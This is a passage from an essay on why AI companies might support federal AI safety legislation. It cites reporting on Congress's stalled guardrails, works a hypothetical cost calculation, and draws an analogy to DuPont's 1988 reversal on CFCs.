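Alarm had not produced a federal law either. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was still no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents recently disclosed by leading laboratories had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

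An incident can still change a company's calculation much more than a cheaper test can. Suppose that after an incident, the hypothetical company expects a 30% chance of later rules costing $1 billion if Congress does nothing, but only a 20% chance if Congress passes a modest law. U would then be minus $100 million. With the other terms unchanged, B would be about minus $69 million, so the company would want the modest law to pass even if compliance became no cheaper.

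DuPont changed course after bad news as well. In 1988, three weeks after its chairman said the science did not justify dramatic cuts, the company announced it would stop making CFCs. Officials told reporters its position had "changed abruptly" after scientists found greater ozone losses than expected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.
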